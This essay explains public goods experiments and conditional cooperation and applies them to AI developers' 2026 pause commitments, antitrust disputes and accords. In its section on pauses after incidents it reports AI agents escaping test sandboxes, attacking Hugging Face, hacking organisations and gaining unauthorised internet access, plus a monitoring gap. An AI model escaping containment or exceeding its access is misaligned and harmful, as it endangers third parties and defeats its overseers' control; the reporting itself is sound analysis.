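# Experiments on conditional cooperation and what they imply for AI developers' pause commitments

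## The public goods game and the idea of conditional cooperation

A public goods game is an experiment in which each member of a small group receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common account that pays out to everybody. Economists use it to study public goods, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for them, as with a public radio station. Standard theory predicts that selfish people will let others pay. In the laboratory, many people contribute anyway, and many of them do so only if they expect the others to contribute too. Economists call this conditional cooperation.

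Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may face a similar choice. Some have made pause commitments, which are public promises to stop or delay training or release under stated conditions. A conditional pause commitment depends on what rival developers do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could push AI companies to underinvest in safety, and that responsible development may therefore mean solving collective action problems between companies. The public goods game is economists' standard laboratory model of such problems. Whether experiments with students playing this game apply to AI companies depends first on whether the companies' payoffs have the same structure as the game's.

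### How the game works

Gächter (2006), in *Conditional cooperation*, describes the usual linear version. Every player starts with the same number of tokens and decides, without knowing what the others are doing, how many to contribute. The experimenter adds up the contributions, multiplies the sum by some factor greater than one, and divides the result equally among all the players, including any who gave nothing. What each player receives for every token that anyone contributes is the marginal per capita return. A player's earnings are then:

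earnings = endowment − own contribution + (marginal per capita return × total contributions of the group)

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens. Every token contributed to a common account returned 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. If all four players contribute everything, the account holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, that player earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the contributors earn 24 each. If one player contributes everything and the others contribute nothing, the contributor earns 8 and the others earn 28 each.

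A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it. In the common account, it is worth 0.4 to each of the four players, or 1.6 in total. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6, whatever the others do, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. This makes giving nothing a dominant strategy, one that pays best against every possible choice by the others. Yet if all four players give nothing, they earn 20 each, when they could have earned 32 each by contributing everything. A situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, although all are better off if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma. The linear game is a social dilemma whenever the marginal per capita return is below 1 but above 1 divided by the number of players, which is 0.25 for four players.

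Two motives can keep a player from contributing. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls them "greed" and "fear". Greed is the extra amount a player earns by defecting when everyone else cooperates, and fear is the amount a player loses by cooperating when nobody else does. The agenda defines them for two players, but the same subtractions work for one player facing three others who all act alike. In the game with 20 tokens, greed is 44 − 32 = 12 and fear is 20 − 8 = 12. The two are equal because a player loses 0.6 for each token contributed in either case. In other games they differ, and the case of the AI developers depends on that difference.

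The game is not hard for participants to understand. Before play began, all 44 participants in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment answered ten control questions correctly. They also knew they would play only once, yet they contributed 6.7 of their 20 tokens on average.

### Reciprocating and calculating

That average combines people who behave quite differently. Fischbacher and colleagues asked each participant how much they would contribute at every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A free rider contributes nothing whatever the others do, which in this experiment meant writing zero 21 times. A conditional cooperator contributes more when others contribute more. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010) defines conditional cooperators more loosely, as people whose contributions rise with their beliefs about what the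 group will give.

It is hard to tell conditional cooperators from free riders by their contributions alone. As Gächter points out, a conditional cooperator who expects the others to contribute nothing will contribute little or nothing, as a free rider would. Conditional cooperation also differs from generosity. Someone who cares only that the public good gets funded should give less after learning that others have already paid for it, whereas a conditional cooperator gives more.

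A player may also match others' contributions for purely selfish reasons, depending on the design of the experiment. Players decide only once in a one-shot game, while in a repeated game they decide again each round, typically for ten rounds, and learn after each round what the other members of their group gave. The experimenter can keep the groups fixed (a "Partner" design) or reshuffle them at random before every round (a "Stranger" design). In a fixed group, a selfish player may contribute in the hope that the others will give more in later rounds. Giving one token costs 0.6, which the player recovers if the other three respond by giving at least 1.5 more tokens in total. Reshuffling removes most of that prospect, since the players who saw the contribution will probably be in another group. In most experiments Partners contribute more than Strangers, which Gächter interprets as a sign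 that people recognise at once which situation they are in.

Strategic cooperation looks like a preference for reciprocating, but Fehr and Fischbacher distinguish the two in *Why social preferences matter*. A reciprocator responds to a friendly or hostile act even without expecting any material gain, while players who cooperate strategically in repeated interactions do so because they expect to profit. This is why Fischbacher and colleagues had their participants play only once. With no later round, a player has no reputation to build, so a willingness to match others can only be a preference.

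An experiment by Gächter and Thöni, which Gächter describes, shows how well free riders can imitate conditional cooperators. They had 105 people play a one-shot game in groups of three, then regrouped them by how much they had contributed, from the three most generous players down to the three least generous. The players learned what their new group members had contributed and then played ten more rounds. Almost everyone in the least generous groups had contributed zero in the one-shot game. These groups still built up some cooperation, but it dropped to zero in the final round. Gächter explains that free riders feign cooperation while there are rounds left in which they can profit from it. Someone who watched only the middle rounds might have mistaken them for conditional cooperators.

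Strategic cooperation therefore depends on players expecting further rounds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) sets out the textbook logic. If selfish players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the end is unknown or there is none, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to withdraw it. However, the result for known endings assumes that all players are selfish and know that the others are too. A selfish player who believes that the group includes real conditional cooperators can gain by contributing early to keep them contributing.

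### Four developers deciding whether to pause

Suppose that four developers each choose between pausing and continuing to race. A developer that pauses loses 5 in revenue and competitive position. Its pause also reduces a danger they all share, and that reduction is worth 3 to each of the four, including the developer that pauses. These numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose each developer that pauses adds 3 to the payoff of all four developers, itself included, and subtracts 5 from its own. If all four pause, each gets 4 × 3 − 5 = 7. If three pause and one races, the racer gets 3 × 3 = 9. If only one pauses, it gets 3 − 5 = −2. This is the public goods game with a yes-or-no choice instead of a choice of how many of 20 tokens to contribute. A developer gets 2 more by racing, however many others pause, but if all four race for that reason, each gets 0 instead of 7.

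The dilemma holds because a developer gives up 5 by pausing, which is more than the pause is worth to that developer (3) but less than it is worth to all four together (12). If its own pause were worth more than 5 to a developer, it would pause whatever the others did. If a pause were worth less than 5 to the four combined, they would do better as a group by racing, at least by their own reckoning, so racing would not be a failure to cooperate.

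*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study of AI racing, shows that whether players face a social dilemma can depend on whether one counts payoffs over a single round or the whole race. Two players choose safe or unsafe development in each round, and in any single round unsafe play earns more whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players also earn more in that round (2 each) than two safe players (1 each), so a single round contains no social dilemma. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, because unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the loss. Mutual safety is therefore the better outcome once the risk exceeds about 13 percent. That risk is private to each player, so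 the game differs from a shared danger, but a company that looks only at the next product cycle may likewise miss a dilemma that exists over a longer period.

### When the benefit requires everyone

In a variant of this game, pausing still costs 5, but the benefit no longer grows with each developer that pauses. Each developer gains 12 if all four pause, and nobody gains anything if even one races. This would be roughly right if the danger came from the most advanced system anyone builds, since a single racer could build it.

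| | Benefits add up (3 to each developer per pause) | Benefit only if all four pause (12 to each) |
|---|---|---|
| All four pause | 7 each | 7 each |
| Three pause, one races | racer 9, others 4 | racer 0, others −5 |
| One pauses, three race | pauser −2, others 3 | pauser −5, others 0 |
| All four race | 0 each | 0 each |

The prize for full cooperation is the same in both columns. What has gone is the reward for defecting. A developer facing three rivals that pause gets 7 by pausing and 0 by racing, so pausing is now its best reply. In the terms of the Center on Long-Term Risk, greed has turned negative and only fear remains, because a developer that pauses alone still loses 5. This is an assurance game: cooperating is each party's best choice, provided that the others cooperate. The name goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, who contrasted the "assurance problem" with the many-player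 dilemma in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, spells out the difference. In Sen's dilemma universal defection is the only stable outcome. In the assurance problem there are two stable outcomes, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting, and the players' difficulty is to arrive at the good one together. (Some definitions of "social dilemma", the Center's among them, are wide enough to take in assurance games. The narrower use keeps the two apart.)

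If a purely selfish developer puts the chance that all three rivals will pause at q, then pausing is worth 12q − 5 on average and racing is worth 0. It should pause if q is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. If it treats the rivals' decisions as independent, it needs to think each rival about 75 percent likely to pause. In the game where benefits add up, no degree of confidence is enough, because a selfish developer that is certain its three rivals will pause still gains 2 by racing. It needs some further reason to pause, such as a law, a penalty, a future in which rivals can retaliate, or a preference for reciprocating.

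Economists and philosophers have not settled which of the two games AI developers are in. Judging from the models, it depends on how large the danger is. Abraham and colleagues model two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. If either country cuts back on safety to go faster, both bear the same expected cost. When the expected gain from jumping ahead exceeds that cost, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of the social dilemma. When the cost is larger, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. They also note that such a system arrives only once and ends the game, which makes it harder to rely on retaliation to keep rivals cooperating.

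*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a situation closer to that of companies. Its two firms care only about profit, and a disaster would permanently end the profits of both. Each firm can change its speed of development at any moment, from a full pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a pause by the other firm does not reduce it. Of racing and restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are in a middle range (the assurance pattern), and only restraint is when the risk is high. Restraint in this model requires no motive beyond profit, but each firm must be able to see what its rival is doing, and restraint becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release.

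The players need not be in the same position. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about two states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find conditions under which both would pause if they trusted each other. Under other conditions, typically when the two are almost level, racing is the only stable outcome. They also find a case in which the leader prefers to pause and the laggard prefers to race. They stress that governments act on the danger they perceive. Companies presumably do too, so two developers with identical prospects could disagree about which game they are playing because one thinks a disaster less likely.

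Most of the experiments on conditional cooperation use the linear game, where a selfish player has no reason to contribute in a single round. The conditional cooperators in them are people to whom something matters more than the money. A developer could be like them. In the game where benefits add up, it would gain 2 by breaking faith with three rivals that have paused. If doing so would trouble its leaders by more than that gain, pausing is its best reply, and it acts as though it were in an assurance game. A purely selfish developer that had promised to pause if the other three did would gain by breaking its promise once they had paused. In the game where the benefit requires all four to pause, it would lose 7 by breaking the promise then.

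## What AI developers have promised about pausing and what they have done

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set beforehand. That promise did not depend on what rivals did, but the safety policies OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted since then both allow the company to do less to limit risks because of a rival's behaviour.

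*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes OpenAI's policy, distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes, also needs them during development. This amounts to a pause commitment, since OpenAI has to hold a model back until the safeguards exist. But a competitor clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

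In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It now commits to delaying development only while it has a significant lead over its competitors.

Both policies thus allow a developer to do less when its rivals do less. TIME reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also commits the company to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, but this is not specifically a promise to pause if they pause.

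### Offers to slow down together

Anthropic came closer to such a promise in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the central passage. If there were systems for checking that rivals complied, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This conditional pause commitment is hedged, because "we expect" is closer to a forecast than a promise.

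The conditions are demanding because they require several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree to stop under the same circumstances, and each to verify that the others have stopped. The developers would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic saw little use in pausing alone. It wrote that this would change who was in front, and that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. If Anthropic is right, the developers' situation is more like the game in which players benefit only if everyone cooperates than like the linear public goods game.

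OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already raised the possibility of an agreement among leading developers, backed by a new international organisation, to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier.

In July 2026 an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing the frontier" to mean moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability.

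On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems and processes, much like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Lastly, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

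Anthropic committed immediately to admitting evaluators, whether or not anyone else did. Evaluators make it easier to check whether a company has slowed down, but admitting them doesn't itself slow development. The limits on the rate of progress, the part of the programme that would require sacrifice, still depended on what other companies and governments would do.

### Pauses after a developer's own incident

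The restraint developers have shown falls into three kinds: a pause after a developer's own incident, a voluntary delay without an incident, and restraint in response to a rival's restraint. Only the third is conditional cooperation. A developer that pauses because its own model has escaped may well have paused regardless of what its rivals were doing.

Most of the pauses of 2026 followed incidents. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed its wider development work. The training pause lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026).

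According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its model, Claude, had hacked three organisations. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

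OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. Training restarted on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* implies that the pause began around 20 September. The Reuters reporter Singh dates the incident to 2 September. If both dates are right, OpenAI kept training for more than two weeks after the incident before it paused.

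Outsiders have confirmed little of the repair work. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

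The developers gave something up by pausing, and other people benefited. But a company whose agents are breaking into other companies' systems also has its own reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits, keeping customers and securing its own network. A developer that pauses to repair its own security may therefore not lose overall, whereas a contributor in the public goods game always loses money on the contribution.

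OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its researchers raised safety concerns about it. KTVU mentions no attack by the model, only the company's remark that it had to balance capability against unauthorised behaviour. The decision was a response to OpenAI's own model and falls somewhere between a reaction to an incident and a precaution.

Some delays in 2026 were involuntary, so they are not evidence of whether developers are willing to cooperate. Fortune reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

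### Delays chosen without an incident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model from November until January at the earliest. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, quotes him as saying the reason was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said that no specific security incident or concern prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes the delay as proactive.

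Anthropic adopted a waiting rule at the same time. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the essay, adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at flagging misuse, and that Amodei wanted Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

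Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. However, METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, so the company was already moving much faster when it delayed. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence of the delay's cost, but it gives no sign that investors expected a heavy loss.

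Whether the delay continues past January depends on Anthropic's own progress, and nothing in the announcement depended on what rivals do. Amodei (2026) also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely, which would also be the company's own judgement. This is unconditional restraint. In a public goods experiment, it would count as a contribution made without knowing what the others would give.

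In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because of the technology's benefits and because authoritarian states must not build it first. Anthropic had written in June that it expected to pause if others verifiably did so. The two statements are compatible if a verified pause across several countries would remove his objection about authoritarian states. But a rival deciding whether to rely on the June statement would have reason to ask which of the two now describes Anthropic's policy.

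Meta may have delayed a model as well. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had mentioned holding back a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He implied in the same remarks that the industry did not need to slow down. Meta had disclosed in August that Muse broke into another company's systems during a misconfigured security test, so this delay may also have followed an incident.

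### Whether any developer has answered a rival's restraint

The replies to Amodei's September essay are the best candidates for conditional cooperation. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his proposal within hours. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, according to the news agency ANI.

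Altman's pledge looks like conditional cooperation, because OpenAI matched a commitment that Anthropic had made first. But there is little evidence that the pledge depended on Anthropic's. METR and Redwood had already had access to OpenAI's systems for their pilot review, and the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI strong reasons to accept outside scrutiny whatever Anthropic did. OpenAI also matched only the part of the programme that doesn't slow any developer down. Accounts of Musk's and Hassabis's replies report that they agreed in principle, but not that either of them postponed a training run.

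OpenAI attributed its September pause to the model that had reached the internet, although the pause can look like stronger evidence because it began about eight days after the essay. In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI cited the pause as an example of a consequential safety decision made "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and said it had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. A conditional cooperator acts on what it believes the others are doing, and OpenAI, by its own account, had little basis for such a belief.

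That statement came out on the same day as Anthropic's delay, a few hours after Amodei's essay. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, to be relaxed as confidence in safety grows. They also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They announced no new pause. OpenAI did publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, although it said the figures were competitively sensitive. Publishing them gives rivals information, which could make later cooperation easier. In his own post that day, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

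Meanwhile, developers kept releasing models. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 10 August, according to the Hindustan Times. Two days later xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6, according to 9to5Mac. Both releases came before Amodei's September essay, so they weren't refusals to follow it. Google's later releases are more telling. Freedom Bunker, a weak source, counts four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Google said the last of these ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic did not stop either. Reuters reported its launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay.

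The companies' one joint set of commitments is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent company) signed with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers of oversight: technical controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. There is no common auditor or single testing method.

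CNA (2026) reports that officials and companies agreed on a timetable at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. None of these terms requires anyone to train or release models more slowly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the message as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

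As of December 2026, the only plausible act of conditional cooperation is Altman's matching pledge, which concerned oversight. No developer is known to have slowed its training because a rival had slowed first. This does not show that the developers are free riders, because nobody has the full schedule of responses for an AI company that Fischbacher and colleagues collected from each participant. Anthropic's June statement covers only the case in which all the important rivals verifiably stop, which has never happened.

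### The antitrust dispute

Unlike players in a public goods game, AI developers can be sued for cooperating. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Their case, Buist v. Anthropic, relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The plaintiffs subscribe to the companies' chatbots and argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. They want treble damages and an injunction.

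The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and rely on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They argue that Amodei's essay was the offer and his rivals' endorsements were the acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

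These are allegations, and they do not show that any company slowed down. In early November, The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the case as a new lawsuit and mentioned no ruling.

Felstead, writing before the lawsuit, explained why the arrangements most likely to work face the greatest legal risk. A developer that pauses on its own risks little, because a case under section 1 requires an agreement. A formal pact to pause could count as a restriction of output, which courts can condemn without considering any justification. An arrangement in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, though one company's failed evaluation would still hold back another company's products. The features that make a pact credible, such as notification, verification and consequences for defecting, also help to prove that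 an agreement exists. A court might not accept safety as a defence, since the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, Felstead's cleanest remedy is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds.

The US administration has shown little sympathy for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in mid-September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Some smaller competitors agreed with him. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules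 behind a waiver. The companies persisted, and by 7 October they had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and the department was reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq cautions that this model does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Developers can therefore probably warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but it remains unsettled whether they may promise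 one another to slow down.

### How the developers' situation differs from the laboratory

The number of developers is close to the usual experimental group of four, but players in the standard experiment have equal endowments and payoffs, and developers are far from equal. A developer with a lead of several months can pause for six weeks and still be ahead, while one that is level with its rivals may fall behind. Developers also differ in influence. Amodei argues that safe practices spread best from the leading company, because companies competing with it for staff and customers then have to imitate them.

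The experiments usually run for about ten similar rounds, but in AI development a single advance may be decisive. If one company's system became able to build its own successors, that company might gain a lead that no later retaliation could undo. Amodei wrote in November that AI could not yet build its successors without human involvement but might be able to in the near future. No developer knows when such an advance will come, or whether it will, so the textbook argument that cooperation breaks down when players know which round is the last does not apply directly. But a developer that believes one is close has less reason to fear later retaliation from rivals.

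Players in the laboratory get their tokens from the experimenter, while developers have already spent large sums before they decide whether to pause. Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised $81 billion. Money already spent should not affect a rational choice, but investors still expect a return on it, and equipment bought for training earns nothing while idle. An executive may also find it harder to stop a project after defending its cost for years.

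Players in a typical experiment learn exactly what the others gave after each round, whereas AI developers learn mostly what their rivals choose to announce. OpenAI has complained that it cannot tell what standards others follow, which suggests that these announcements reveal little. A company could pause a publicised training run while continuing research that outsiders cannot see.

Finally, everyone who can spoil the result of a public goods game belongs to the group, whereas the six companies that signed the White House accord are all American. Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American developer paused for six weeks and the Chinese developers did not, the pause would use up 12 to 23 percent of a lead of that size.

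## How many people are conditional cooperators

Roughly half of the participants in a typical experiment are conditional cooperators, though published shares range from about 44 to 80 percent. Shares of free riders vary even more in relative terms, from about 7 to 34 percent. The spread comes partly from differences between samples and partly from how researchers define the types. Many people who look like conditional cooperators may also have misunderstood the game.

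### The strategy method

To classify someone, an experimenter needs to know what that person would do in many situations, most of which will never arise. The strategy method therefore asks players to state in advance what they would do for every possible choice by the others. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the method in 1967, and Fischbacher and colleagues adapted it to the public goods game.

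Their participants made two decisions, both without knowing what the others had chosen. For the unconditional contribution, they decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into the common account. For the table of conditional contributions, they decided how many to put in for each average the other three might contribute, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 20. They had as much time as they wanted.

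A random draw made both decisions count for money, so people could not claim to be generous in the table without risking money. After everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die to pick a member of each group. That member's contribution came from the table, while the other three gave their unconditional contributions. Everyone therefore had a one-in-four chance of being bound by the table, and any row could be the one used.

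Suppose three players contribute 4, 6 and 8 tokens, and the die picks the fourth player. The three contributions average 6, so the experimenter looks up the row for 6 in that player's table. If the entry is 5, the fourth player contributes 5. The account then holds 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each player, which leaves the fourth with 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2.

A selfish player who understands this should enter zero in every row. The table applies only after the other three have committed their tokens, so entering a higher number cannot get them to give more, and the player still loses 0.6 on each token contributed.

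### From 44 students to several thousand people

The participants were 44 undergraduates in Zurich, none of them studying economics. Twenty-two were conditional cooperators and 13 were free riders. Six had "hump-shaped" tables. They roughly matched the others' contributions up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others' average exactly in every row, and just 12 percent of all the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than it. Most gave somewhat less than the others, which is called imperfect conditional cooperation. When people play repeatedly, this can make contributions fall even in a group without free riders.

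A sample of 44 is too small to estimate these shares precisely. By the usual formula for sampling error, the result is compatible with a true share of conditional cooperators anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent. In *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, and free riding was frequent. Very few people contributed a fixed positive amount whatever the others did.

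The replications had not all used the same criteria, so Thöni and Volk reclassified everyone under revised definitions:

- A free rider enters zero in every row.
- An unconditional cooperator enters the same positive amount in every row.
- A conditional cooperator's entries rise with the others' contributions. They either never fall from one row to the next or have a correlation of at least 0.5 with what the others give.
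- A triangle cooperator's entries rise and then fall, as in the hump-shaped tables from Zurich.
- Everyone else counts as "other".

The pattern also appears outside Switzerland. *Measuring conditional cooperation* (Herrmann and Thöni, 2009) found a similar share of conditional cooperators among Russian participants, but a different mix of the other types. *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* classified 43.6 percent of its 282 participants as conditional cooperators and 24.8 percent as free riders.

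Conditional cooperation is also common outside student samples. In *Who Cooperates?*, Bechtel and Scheve (2017) ran a public goods game in representative surveys of 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Almost half used a conditionally cooperative strategy, and these people were on average richer, younger and better educated than the rest. The surveys also experimentally varied what respondents expected others to contribute, and those led to expect more gave more. This is stronger evidence of conditional cooperation than a correlation between expectations and contributions, which could arise because generous people assume that others are generous too.

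### How much matching counts as cooperation

Under the standard definitions, someone who gives 1 token when the others average 10, and 4 tokens when they average 20, can count as a conditional cooperator. In *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game*, Schäffer, Král and Kun (2025) object that a person who consistently gives less than the others should not be called a cooperator.

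A study in Hungary gave the table to 265 people, mostly university students. Under the original criteria, 80.4 percent were conditional cooperators and only 6.8 percent were free riders. A stricter classification in the same study counted people as cooperators only if they at least matched the others. Of the full sample, 42.6 percent were perfect conditional cooperators, who matched exactly, and another 16.6 percent never gave less than the others and sometimes gave more. A further 13.6 percent were classed as "conditional free riders", who never gave more than the others and usually gave less. The share who never gave as much as a quarter of their endowment was 10.6 percent.

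The distinction is useful, but the percentages probably overstate how willing the respondents are to match the others. Nobody was paid, so matching cost them nothing. In Zurich, where matching cost money, only 4 of the 44 participants (9 percent) matched exactly.

### Whether people stay the same type

If conditional cooperation is a trait, the same people should show it in other games. *Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games* (Eichenseer and Moser, 2019) tested this with 232 Americans recruited online. Each person filled in the contribution table and also played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and each player chooses whether to send or keep their points. If both send, each ends with 20, and if both keep, each ends with 10. If only one sends, that player gets nothing and the other gets 30. Participants stated what they would do as second mover if the first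 player sent and if the first player kept. Those who would send only if the first player had sent counted as conditional cooperators, and those who would keep their points regardless counted as selfish.

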